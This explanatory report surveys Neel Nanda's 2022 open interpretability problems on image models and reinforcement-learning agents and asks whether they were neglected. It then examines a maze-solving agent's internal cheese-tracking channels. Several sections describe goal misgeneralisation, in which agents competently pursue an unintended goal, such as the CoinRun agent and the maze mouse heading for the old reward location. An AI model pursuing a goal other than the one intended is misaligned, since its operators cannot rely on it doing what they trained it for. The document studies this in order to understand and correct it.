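# Interpretability of image models and reinforcement-learning agents after 2022: which open problems were neglected, and why

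## What were the 2022 problems on image models and reinforcement-learning agents?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training rather than from a programmer, so the people who build one usually cannot say how it reaches its answers. Researchers try to work backwards from the weights to a procedure that a person can follow. Much of the early work studied image classifiers, above all InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014. By late 2022 most of the field had moved to language models.

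In December 2022 the researcher Neel Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts meant to give newcomers something to work on. One post covered image models and another covered reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to act in a game or other environment. The two posts contain 39 problems, and a few basic ideas recur in nearly all of them.

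### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

An activation is the number that a unit inside a network outputs for a given input. For example, a unit with two inputs might have weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.8 give −1.1, but a common rule, the ReLU, turns negative results into zero, so the unit's activation is zero. In a convolutional network, the same small set of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and produces one activation at each position. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel.

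A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for example that a patch of the picture contains a curve or dog fur. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls the notion fuzzy and explains it mostly by examples. The usual working hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis per unit. Nanda believes this because networks mostly add and multiply by matrices, and those operations can easily compute how far a set of activations extends along a direction. If two units output (3, 4) and the direction for "curve" is (0.6, 0.8), the result is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which indicates a strong curve. In a layer that allows negative values, an output of (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, which indicates no curve even though both units are far from zero.

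A network can also store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For example, two units might store three features along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). When only the third feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along the first direction still gives a false signal of 0.71. The first unit responds to both the first and third features, which may be unrelated, and researchers call such a unit polysemantic. A circuit is a set of connected units and weights that together compute something identifiable.

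A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations. To test whether a chess network's activations encode that a king is in check, a researcher collects activations from thousands of positions, labels each position, and fits the probe's weights to the labels. Suppose the fitted weights are 2 and −1, with a constant of −1. Activations of (2, 1) then score 2, which the standard logistic formula converts to a 0.88 probability that the king is in check. Activations of (0, 1) score −2, which converts to 0.12. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it.

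Activation patching tests whether a model uses a given activation to produce its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts for a language model. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one chosen activation overwritten by the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If the model's score for Paris minus its score for Rome is +4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second, and overwriting one layer raises the second figure to +2, that layer accounts for 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. Patching holds fixed whatever the two prompts share, such as the language and the sentence form, whereas ablation, which sets an activation to zero, does not.

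A component can matter even when patching it leaves the output unchanged, as an example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. If a later unit needs both A and B, restoring A alone in a run with the wrong input changes nothing, but spoiling A in a run with the right input does change the output. If either A or B is enough, restoring one changes the output but spoiling one does not. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, can therefore be wrong when it takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere. Patching also requires two inputs that differ in only one respect. Such pairs are easy to make with sentences but much harder with photographs, a difficulty that Nanda raised in one of the image problems.

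With a probe, a researcher finds only what he or she thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of searching for directions with no such list in hand, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. It is a small extra network with two parts. The encoder turns a set of activations x into a longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations, x̂, as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its strength:

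z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in z)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction loss, which is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is weighted by λ. Suppose x is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3, 4 and 0 rebuild x exactly, and so do strengths of 0, 0 and 5. The penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the first set and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second, which uses only one feature.

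The penalty also favours slightly understating a feature's strength. If the true strength is 5, reporting 4.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, which total less than the 0.5 penalty for reporting 5 exactly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this shrinkage and a later design, TopK, that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. The autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) expands the 768 activations of an image patch into 8,192 possible features and recovers 99.8% of the variance. That means it reproduces the activations well, but it doesn't establish that the image network itself works with those 8,192 features.

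### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

A policy is the function, here a neural network, that an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In a maze, it might take in a picture and output a probability for each of four moves. Nobody tells the agent the correct moves. Instead, the environment returns a reward (say 1 for reaching the exit), and training raises the probability of moves that preceded a better result than expected. In policy-gradient methods, a second output, the value function, estimates the expected reward. If the estimate was 0.4 and the agent earned 1, the surplus of 0.6 raises the probability of the moves the agent made; if the agent earned nothing, the shortfall of 0.4 lowers it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used version, limits how far one update can shift the policy. In Q-learning, the network learns to estimate the future reward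 from each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. With either method, the training data keep changing because the agent's own behaviour produces them. In the reinforcement-learning post of *200 COP in MI*, Nanda expected this to make training especially hard to study, since the first step of a long plan is only worth taking if the agent will get the later steps right.

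### The list and its grades

According to the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda had worked on language-model circuits at Anthropic, was then doing independent research, and soon afterward joined DeepMind's language-model interpretability team. The sequence reflects that background in its nine problem categories, which are toy language models, circuits in real language models, networks trained on algorithmic tasks, superposition, training dynamics, techniques and tooling, image models, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models learn. Each post gives reasons to care about the area, then lists resources and problems, and most add practical advice.

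Nanda gave every problem a difficulty grade, which he described as a rough guess. An A is a good beginner's problem that might take a few days to two weeks for someone with the basic skills. A B is within a beginner's reach but needs at least several weeks. A C is harder or vaguer, perhaps a two- or three-month internship project, and Nanda did not recommend it to people just starting out. A D is an ambitious idea that still needs planning before anyone can begin. Many problems have a range, such as B–C, because they come in an easier and a harder version. Nanda also starred the problems he found exciting, including 13 of the 18 on image models and 17 of the 21 on reinforcement learning.

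The numbers come from Jay Bailey, who collected the problems in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* so that people could sort them and avoid duplicating work. A public tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, differs from the posts in one place. It gives a sub-item of problem 8.8 its own number, so every later reinforcement-learning problem is numbered one higher and the section ends at 8.22.

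The tracker also replaces each range with a single grade, and neither section has an A there. In the posts, only two of the 39 problems have a range that includes A, and both are invitations to browse or choose a topic. The category on learned features in language models has more than twenty A's in the tracker. Because the list was meant for beginners, this large difference could have reduced follow-up work even if everyone had thought the problems important.

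In July 2024 Nanda added a note that the list was fairly out of date, giving the absence of sparse autoencoders as an example. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said the list had helped people enter the field but that many of its ideas were behind current research.

### The 18 image problems

| Family | Problem | Grade | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other architectures | 7.1 | B–C | Reverse-engineer a ResNet, starting with feature visualisation |
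| | 7.2 | B–C | Combine image-circuit and transformer-circuit techniques on a vision transformer |
| | 7.3 | C | Reverse-engineer ConvNeXt |
| InceptionV1 circuits | 7.4 | B–C | Hand-code curve detectors, for instance with colour |
| | 7.5 | C | Hand-code other circuits, starting with early layers |
| | 7.6 | D | Test the published curve circuit by causal scrubbing |
| | 7.7 | B | Look for families of analogous neurons in late layers |
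| | 7.8 | C | Work out what is going on in polysemantic neurons |
| | 7.9 | A–B | Browse the weights for circuits and recurring patterns |
| | 7.14 | C | Retrain the network with saved checkpoints and see whether curve detectors appear suddenly |
| | 7.15 | B | Find out whether activation patching works |
| CLIP | 7.10 | B | Examine the weights between adjacent layers |
| | 7.11 | B–C | Reverse-engineer any circuit rigorously |
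| | 7.12 | B–C | Apply transformer techniques to the attention heads on the image side |
| | 7.13 | B | Refine the method for generating text that strongly activates a neuron |
| Diffusion models | 7.16 | B–C | Visualise neurons and see whether any are interpretable |
| | 7.17 | B | Look for neurons that respond to an artist's style |
| | 7.18 | B | Compare the circuits active at different noise levels |

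The first family of problems concerns how much of the earlier work was specific to one network. Nanda wanted to know how much effort would be wasted if the field changed architecture, and whether understanding one model makes the next one easier to understand. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes them with attention, as language models process words. ConvNeXt combines ideas from both. The suggested first step for ResNets was feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels little by little until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible.

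The InceptionV1 family of problems is the largest because earlier researchers had left so much to build on. They had understood one circuit, which detects curves, well enough to write its weights by hand. Problems 7.4 and 7.5 extend that work. Problem 7.6 would test the explanation of the curve circuit more strictly with causal scrubbing, a Redwood Research method that replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then checks whether the behaviour survives. For this problem, Nanda warned that images are hard to control precisely. The families in 7.7 are groups of neurons that do the same job for different cases, such as curves at eight angles or dogs facing left and right, so once one member is understood, the others take little extra work.

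CLIP is a model that takes an image and a caption and scores how well they match. Some of its neurons respond to abstract concepts. Nanda mentioned one that responds both to pictures of Donald Trump and to MAGA hats. Researchers had catalogued such neurons but had not worked out in detail how the network builds them, and problems 7.10 and 7.11 address this gap. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Early steps presumably settle the layout and later steps the detail, so problem 7.18 is to find out whether they use different circuits.

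Nanda cautioned that his area was language models and that he would not be surprised if the post contained errors or missed great problems. He admired the image work and said it had helped convince him that reverse engineering was possible. He wrote that very few people had worked on it and that it had left many loose ends. Still, he guessed that, other things being equal, extra effort should go to language models.

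### The 21 reinforcement-learning problems

| Family | Problem | Grade | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style networks | 8.1 | B–C | Repeat part of the AlphaZero chess study on Leela Chess Zero |
| | 8.2 | C–D | Try the same on an open-source Go agent |
| | 8.3 | C–D | Train a small version on a game such as tic-tac-toe and study it |
| | 8.4 | D | Find out how Leela computes a feature |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 8.5 | B–C | Explain one of the published examples |
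| | 8.6 | B | Start with two tiny networks, Tree Gridworld and Monster Gridworld |
| | 8.7 | C | Predict the misgeneralisation of a CoinRun agent |
| Decision transformers and relatives | 8.8 | B–C | Apply transformer-circuit techniques to a decision transformer |
| | 8.9 | B–C | Train and interpret an algorithm-distillation model |
| Human feedback | 8.10 | D | Compare CarperAI's model with an ordinary language model |
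| | 8.11 | C | Look for circuits for longer-term planning |
| | 8.12 | C | Interpret the reward model |
| | 8.13 | D | Train and interpret a toy version with one or two layers |
| Learned planning | 8.14 | C | Look for planning in a small agent of the kind Guez and colleagues trained |
| Small agents | 8.15 | B | Interpret a policy-gradient agent in a gridworld |
| | 8.16 | B–C | The same for an OpenAI Gym task |
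| | 8.17 | C | The same for an Atari game such as Pong |
| | 8.18 | B–D | Any of these with Q-learning |
| | 8.19 | B–D | Train a second network to copy an agent, then interpret the copy |
| Training dynamics | 8.20 | B–D | Follow an agent one already understands back through its training |
| Open choice | 8.21 | A–D | Pick an agent from any other paper |

The separate tasks in *200 COP in MI* address a few large questions: whether agents model their environment or rely on a collection of rules of thumb, whether they plan, and whether they have an internal representation of a goal that a researcher could locate. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, was the natural starting point. Tom McGrath and colleagues had already used probes to find human chess concepts in it, and Leela Chess Zero is a similar open-source program. For problem 8.1, Nanda suggested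 non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks a large table of activations into a few additive patterns that researchers can then try to name. Problem 8.4 is to work out how the network computes its concepts, rather than only which ones are present.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent still ran to the old position and otherwise played well. Problem 8.7 had a better start than most, because *Understanding RL Vision* had already analysed an agent that failed only about 1 in 200 CoinRun levels, and had traced how objects such as coins, enemies and obstacles raised or lowered its value function.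 The remaining task was to predict the wrong goal from the agent's internals before moving the coin.

A decision transformer predicts the next action from a record of play and a target reward. In algorithm distillation, a related method, a small transformer reads a sequence of moves in an unfamiliar task and produces sensible next moves. Nanda guessed, without much confidence, that a small transformer might be the easiest kind of agent to interpret. He suspected that transformers represent discrete logical structure more naturally than convolutional networks do, and that attention makes it easier to trace how information moves through the network. The human-feedback problems concern language models tuned against a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Nanda knew of little work on reward models and thought that even typing in text and looking at the scores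 would be a useful start.

Problem 8.14 concerns a claim by Guez and colleagues that agents with no built-in simulator of their environment had learned to plan anyway. It is one of the section's four problems without a star. Problem 8.19 is based on a guess that an agent's early training may leave behind "vestigial organs", circuits that once helped but no longer do. A network trained only to copy the finished agent might lack these circuits and be easier to interpret.

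In the post, Nanda recommended discrete states and actions, tasks in which the current state is all the agent needs to know, and the smallest network that still works. He cautioned against tasks so simple that the agent merely memorises a series of steps. He also suggested finding two nearly identical situations in which the agent acts differently, and patching activations between them. He was unsure about the advice to use small networks, because small image models had proved harder to interpret than large ones, although the opposite was true of language models.

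Nanda also disclaimed expertise in reinforcement learning, calling his views "fairly uninformed takes", and he named only two main papers that had tried to reverse-engineer reinforcement-learning agents. A later survey, *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, partly supports that impression, reporting that researchers had looked for human concepts less often in model-free agents, which have no built-in simulator, than in other agents. Nanda expected some progress, since an agent's policy is still a neural network and the same techniques should apply, but he expected it to be harder than in other areas. He warned that a problem rated B for difficulty in this section was probably harder than a B in the others. He thought reinforcement learning was "plausibly" a bad starter project for someone new to machine learning or interpretability, but added that anyone excited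 about it should not let him discourage them.

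## Did these problems draw less follow-up than the language-model ones?

Nanda's warnings and difficulty grades are reasons to expect that few people took up the image and reinforcement-learning problems, but they don't show that few did. Whether the problems were neglected also depends partly on what "neglected" means. An area can be neglected in absolute numbers, meaning that almost nobody works on it. It can be neglected relative to language models, even if it is fairly busy. Or it can be neglected relative to its importance, meaning that an extra project there would be worth more than one elsewhere. Counting can give rough answers for the first two senses, but the third also requires a judgement about how much the problems matter.

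Follow-up here means published work that answers or advances a listed problem, whether or not the researchers knew about the list. The public tracker is the closest thing to an existing count.

### The public tracker

The tracker *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the nominal 200 problems into 339 entries. Its "Existing Work" column lists finished posts and papers, and another column lists work in progress. In May 2026 its complete list, *Card View for COP*, had 13 marks under "Existing Work". The table also gives the votes each of Nanda's posts received on the forum LessWrong.

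| Section of the list | Entries | "Existing Work" marks | Forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 | 40 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 4 | 16 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 4 | 33 |
| Superposition | 45 | 1 | 34 |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 0 | 16 |
| Techniques and tooling | 59 | 3 | 13 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 1 | 25 |
| Learned features in language models | 63 | 0 | 24 |

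Outside the image and reinforcement-learning sections, there are 12 marks in 299 entries, or about 4%. At that rate, the 40 entries in those two sections would have about 1.6 marks. They have one, for a study of a decision transformer (problem 8.8).

To see whether that shortfall could be due to chance, suppose that every entry had a 4% chance of a mark, independently of the others. The chance that 40 entries have no marks is 0.96⁴⁰, or about 0.195, and the chance that they have exactly one is 40 × 0.04 × 0.96³⁹, or about 0.326. These add up to about 0.52, so 40 entries would have one mark or none about half the time even if people had treated the two sections exactly like the rest.

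No result could have shown neglect, because even zero marks would have had about a one-in-five chance of occurring by luck. Researchers usually want less than one in twenty before they rule luck out. For zero marks to meet that threshold, the other sections would have needed a rate above 7%, or about 22 marks instead of 12. The 12 may also overstate the amount of separate work, because three of them are for automatically detecting three kinds of attention head, which a single tool could do.

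The lack of marks is more surprising for learned features than for image models. At a rate of 4%, the 63 entries on learned features would have no marks about one time in 13, while the 18 on image models would have none nearly half the time. So if the tracker is evidence of any neglect, it is evidence that a language-model section was neglected, even though that section was unusually beginner-friendly. Many of its problems involve browsing neurons, though, and a beginner could learn a lot that way without producing anything to report.

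### What the tracker misses

The tracker began as a tidier version of Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, and the two then ran side by side. Volunteers were still adding dated notes to the spreadsheet in May 2025, more than a year after the last dated note in the tracker. A copy of the spreadsheet from September 2025 covers the first 98 problems, up to number 4.4. By a generous count, 19 of these have existing work: 6 on circuits in language models, 11 on algorithmic tasks and 2 on superposition. The copy of the tracker is eight months newer but has only nine marks for the same 98 problems. For example, two problems in the spreadsheet have links to an October 2023 explanation of how a transformer adds numbers, and the tracker has nothing for either.

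The count is generous because, along with published papers, it includes hackathon projects, a "partial solution" from a university course, and a paper that somebody thought "may tackle" the problem.

The spreadsheet's record of language problems isn't comparable with the tracker's record of image and agent problems, because the tracker also lacks about half of the language work. If the records were comparable, a total of one or no pieces of existing work for 40 entries would be strong evidence of neglect, since the spreadsheet's rate of 19% predicts nearly eight.

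Difficulty would also distort the comparison. In the spreadsheet, 8 of the 13 problems with a plain A grade have existing work (62%), compared with 11 of the other 85 (13%). This supports the suspicion that easy problems drew most of the follow-up from newcomers. The image and reinforcement-learning sections have no plain A's, so both should have drawn less recorded work than the list as a whole, even if people found the subjects equally interesting.

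Both records depend on volunteers, who have to know that the list exists, decide that a piece of work counts, leave a comment, and wait for the maintainer to approve it. Very few people did this. The tracker has 12 notes about work in progress, and the volunteer who built the tracker wrote five of them, all on superposition.

Researchers who never read the list have no reason to report their results to it. The planning problem, 8.14, is a clear case. Researchers have since found planning inside a reinforcement-learning agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, but *RL interpretability*, the tracker's page of open reinforcement-learning problems, still lists the problem (as 8.15). A comment from one more volunteer would have brought the two sections' total to two marks, slightly above the 1.6 expected.

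### Counts of published papers

Bibliographic databases avoid this weakness, since a paper can appear there whether or not its authors knew about the list. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) searched several of them. In Web of Science, "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, while "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 for 2024 alone. By this measure the entire field was tiny, and work on image models and agents could only be a fraction of it. The paper also gives a total of 24 for a search on "mechanistic interpretability" in April 2025, fewer than the 35 that the yearly figures add up to, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

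Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two problems with such searches. The first, exclusion, is that a relevant paper may never use the search phrase, either because its authors don't know the term or because their method, such as probing, has an older name. The second, broadness, is that biologists and engineers also write about mechanisms. Most of the results in the medical database PubMed had nothing to do with explaining neural networks. Much early work also appeared on blogs and forums, which these databases do not index. This gap matters a good deal here because the list itself appeared on a forum.

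A looser definition gives a much larger count. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a study of trends in explaining language technology, started from 14,676 papers retrieved through Semantic Scholar. A language model kept those that were about text and that proposed, used or discussed any interpretability method, which left 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024. In a hand check of 100 papers, 96% of those the model had kept were relevant. But the total includes much work that is not mechanistic, and the study has no matching figure for images or agents. Comparing its 2,009 papers with a few dozen from Web of Science would mostly reflect the difference between the two definitions.

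Neither search separates papers by the kind of network they study. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka do so indirectly by listing 11 milestones in the field between 2020 and 2023. One milestone concerns an image model, the 2020 work on InceptionV1 circuits, which predates Nanda's list. None concerns a reinforcement-learning agent. The closest is a study of Othello-GPT, which learned to predict moves from records of games rather than by earning rewards. Most of the others concern language models such as GPT-2 or small transformers. The list is decent evidence of which results two reviewers considered important, but it leaves out ordinary papers and stops too early to include most follow-up to the 2022 problems.

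Such counts also depend on which papers a review includes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explicitly includes studies of language models, vision transformers, other generative transformers, and vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. It includes related architectures only when they are relevant to the methods, and excludes "unrelated neural architectures". A study of a vision transformer therefore qualifies automatically, while a study of a convolutional network or a small maze-playing agent has to be relevant to the methods. A low count of agent papers in such a review would be weak evidence that few exist.

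### Workshop programmes

Workshops offer a better comparison, because their organisers accept short and unfinished work and publish complete lists of titles. In June 2025 CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision. Its proceedings, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), contain 11 papers, including ones on ResNet18, InceptionV1, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Each of the four families of image problems therefore has at least one paper on the right kind of model, though not necessarily an answer. The Stable Diffusion paper, for example, is about generating medical images, which was not one of Nanda's problems. Even so, the tracker had no mark for any image problem 11 months after the workshop, so its zero for image models is at least partly due to poor record-keeping.

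The number 11 is also an imperfect measure. The MIV workshop's *Call for papers* (2025) limited proceedings papers to four pages plus an appendix and invited previously published work to a separate track. The proceedings therefore leave out longer studies presented at the workshop, and the count gives a four-page note the same weight as it would a year-long project.

The 2026 successor, CVPR's *How Do Vision Models Work?* (HOW) workshop, widened its subject from mechanistic analysis to how vision models learn, represent and reason in general. It again contains 11 papers, but several concern attribution or counterfactual explanations, which connect a model's output to parts of the image rather than to the model's internal computation. So the number of mechanistic papers at this venue probably fell, even though the total held steady. The number across all venues may not have fallen, since some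 mechanistic papers went elsewhere. For example, CVPR's *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2026) includes a mechanistic analysis of diffusion models and a paper that tries to replace the activations of vision transformers with more interpretable ones.

A general meeting is more useful for comparing this work with research on language models than a specialist workshop, which can only show that the work exists. NEMI (2025), the second New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, had 75 posters in August 2025. Judging by the titles, 5 concern image models or image generators, and another 6 concern vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. No title mentions a game-playing or reinforcement-learning agent. Most of the other posters are about language models.

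That is a large absolute gap between images and language, but image problems were a small part of Nanda's list, at 18 of the tracker's 339 entries (5%). Image models and generators account for 7% of the NEMI posters. Relative to their share of the list, image models did not draw especially little follow-up.

The problems about agents drew less follow-up. Nanda's 21 reinforcement-learning problems make up 6.5% of the entries, and at the same share about five of the 75 posters would have been about agents, but none were. If each poster independently had a 6.5% chance of being about an agent, the chance of seeing none would be under 1%. This is the clearest numerical sign in any of these sources that agents were neglected relative to language models, but it comes from one regional meeting, where a few local laboratories can strongly affect the programme. People who study agents may also prefer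 to present at reinforcement-learning conferences. Four of the 21 problems were about language models tuned with human feedback, and a few of the posters on reasoning in language models may come close to those. Without those four problems, the expected number of posters is still about four.

Keyword searches can also exclude relevant papers. Only 1 of the 11 papers in the MIV proceedings and 4 of the 75 NEMI posters have "mechanistic interpretability" in their titles. Databases also search abstracts and keywords, so they would find more of them. But most titles in both groups omit the phrase, which suggests that keyword searches undercount the whole field, not only its work on images.

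The field was also growing quickly. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, put attendance at the general workshop of the 2025 NeurIPS conference at more than 600. In a field growing this way, the number of papers on image models can rise every year while their share falls. Someone who remembers the InceptionV1 period, when image models were the main subject, could reasonably feel that people had left the area even if more were working on it than before.

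### Interest and importance

Forum votes give some idea of how interested readers were when the list came out. The reinforcement-learning post received 25 votes and the image post 18. The other seven problem posts ranged from 13 to 40, with a median of 24. The image post received more votes than the post on circuits in real language models, one of the two sections with the most recorded follow-up. Voting takes little effort, and a reader could admire the reinforcement-learning post and still follow its advice to start with something easier. But the votes make it less likely that people passed over these problems simply because the subjects bored them.

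Expert opinion is mixed. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) called for the field to expand into domains such as vision and reinforcement learning. The organisers of the MIV workshop (2025) wrote that mechanistic interpretability "remains underutilized in computer vision", although they thought it had transformed the study of language models. Organisers have a reason to present their subject as overlooked, so the review is stronger evidence. Nanda starred problems in both sections but leaned towards language models over images, which is consistent because a problem can be exciting and still be less worthwhile than the alternative.

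The counts can't resolve that disagreement. A ratio of ten language-model papers to one image-model paper, for example, may be sensible or even too low if the main reason to do interpretability is to make deployed language models safer and little of what people learn from images carries over, but it is a mistake if image models are an easier place to discover how neural networks compute in general. For agents, the equivalent question is whether studying a network that plays a small game can reveal anything about goals and planning that researchers could not learn more directly from a language model.

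## What did the maze-solving agent show about goals inside a network?

Some of the best evidence about goals inside a network comes from a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with PPO on a maze game from Procgen, a set of games that generate a new level for each round. The cheese can be anywhere in the standard game, but they kept it in the top-right corner during training and then moved it to random squares. The mouse still found its way through mazes it had never seen, but it went to the corner instead of the cheese.

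Getting lost would be a different kind of failure, and Langosco and colleagues give a formal test to tell the two apart. Take the path τ that a policy follows in the new environment. It could come from an agent that pursues some reward function R, or from a "device" d, which means any fixed rule for choosing moves. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the candidates with prior weights η:

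p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and the agent explanation gives the policy's paths a higher probability, on average, than the device explanation does. In a small gridworld, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower values mean higher probability, so the path was about eight million times likelier under the agent explanation. A policy that had only memorised its moves scored 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, which favours the device explanation. The test uses only behaviour, so a network can pass it without containing anything a researcher could identify as a goal.

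### Predicting where the mouse will go

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of these networks and posted their first results on a forum in March, under the title *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Much the same team added most of the measurements in October, in a paper of the same title (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023).

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks. For network n, the cheese could appear anywhere in the top-right n × n squares. Turner's team mostly studied the fifth network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Its input is a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps.

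The choice of network matters because the networks were trained with the cheese in different places. For the first network, the cheese was always in the same corner square, so going there earned the full reward, and the mouse does go there. For the fifth, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, so a mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed it in training. In tests, the mouse from the fifth network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and occasionally to neither.

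To find out what the choice depends on, Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside its training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. They then fitted a logistic regression, which works like a probe but applies its weights, or coefficients, to measurements of the maze instead of activations. Using three distances, the regression predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, making a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

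| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so greater distance makes the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. The last one interested the team most, because an agent that only minimized the number of steps to its reward would not be affected by cheese being close by on the other side of a wall. Mini and colleagues concluded that visual closeness itself helps to trigger cheese-seeking.

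The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Mini and colleagues report that the sign of this coefficient never changed between regressions, but in their tables it is +0.523 when the model includes all six promising measurements and −0.516 when it includes only these three. Across 13 of Langosco's networks, the coefficient is zero in three and positive in one. In a discussion under the forum post, the team also reported that the measurement did not help in some regressions on a second set of mazes. The evidence for an effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is much stronger, with a negative coefficient in all 13 networks.

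The mouse's choice is partly predictable from the situation. A single scoring rule that gives less weight to cheese far from the corner could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't establish that the network contains two goals.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels one at a time and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese in a maze editor, the positive patch moved with it. The team found 11 channels that behaved this way by eye.

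They tested the idea by resampling, a form of activation patching based on causal scrubbing. While the mouse is in maze A, the researcher replaces the activations of the 11 channels with those from a run on maze B, which has different walls but has its cheese on the same square. If those channels carry only the position of the cheese, the mouse should behave as before. The researcher then repeats the test with a maze whose cheese is on a different square, which should change the mouse's behaviour.

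Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was on the same square. This difference is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's position and that later layers use it. But 11% is well above zero, so the channels must also carry something else that affects the mouse's choice.

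A broader measurement gave a smaller difference. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the mouse's action probabilities changed by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was elsewhere. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. Turner had expected a clearer result, but the average probably understates the effect because most squares in a maze have only one sensible way to go, wherever the cheese is.

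### Moving the target by hand

If channel 55 gives the cheese's position to the rest of the network, writing a false position into it should redirect the mouse. The team set one activation in the channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

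To measure how well this works, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated how probable the direct route to that square became. Long routes are always less probable than short ones, so they took the geometric mean of the t moves on the route:

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of making move a in square s. If a route has two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, P is √0.36, or 0.6. On 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels with a smaller value, +1.0, gave 0.695.

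These figures are average probabilities for single moves, not rates of reaching the target. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a direct route of ten moves only 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. The real success rates may differ, because the mouse could still arrive after a detour and the averages combine easy squares with hard ones. The nearest thing to a success rate is a team member's off-the-cuff estimate, given under the forum post, of about 50% for sending the mouse to the top left and about 14% for the bottom right.

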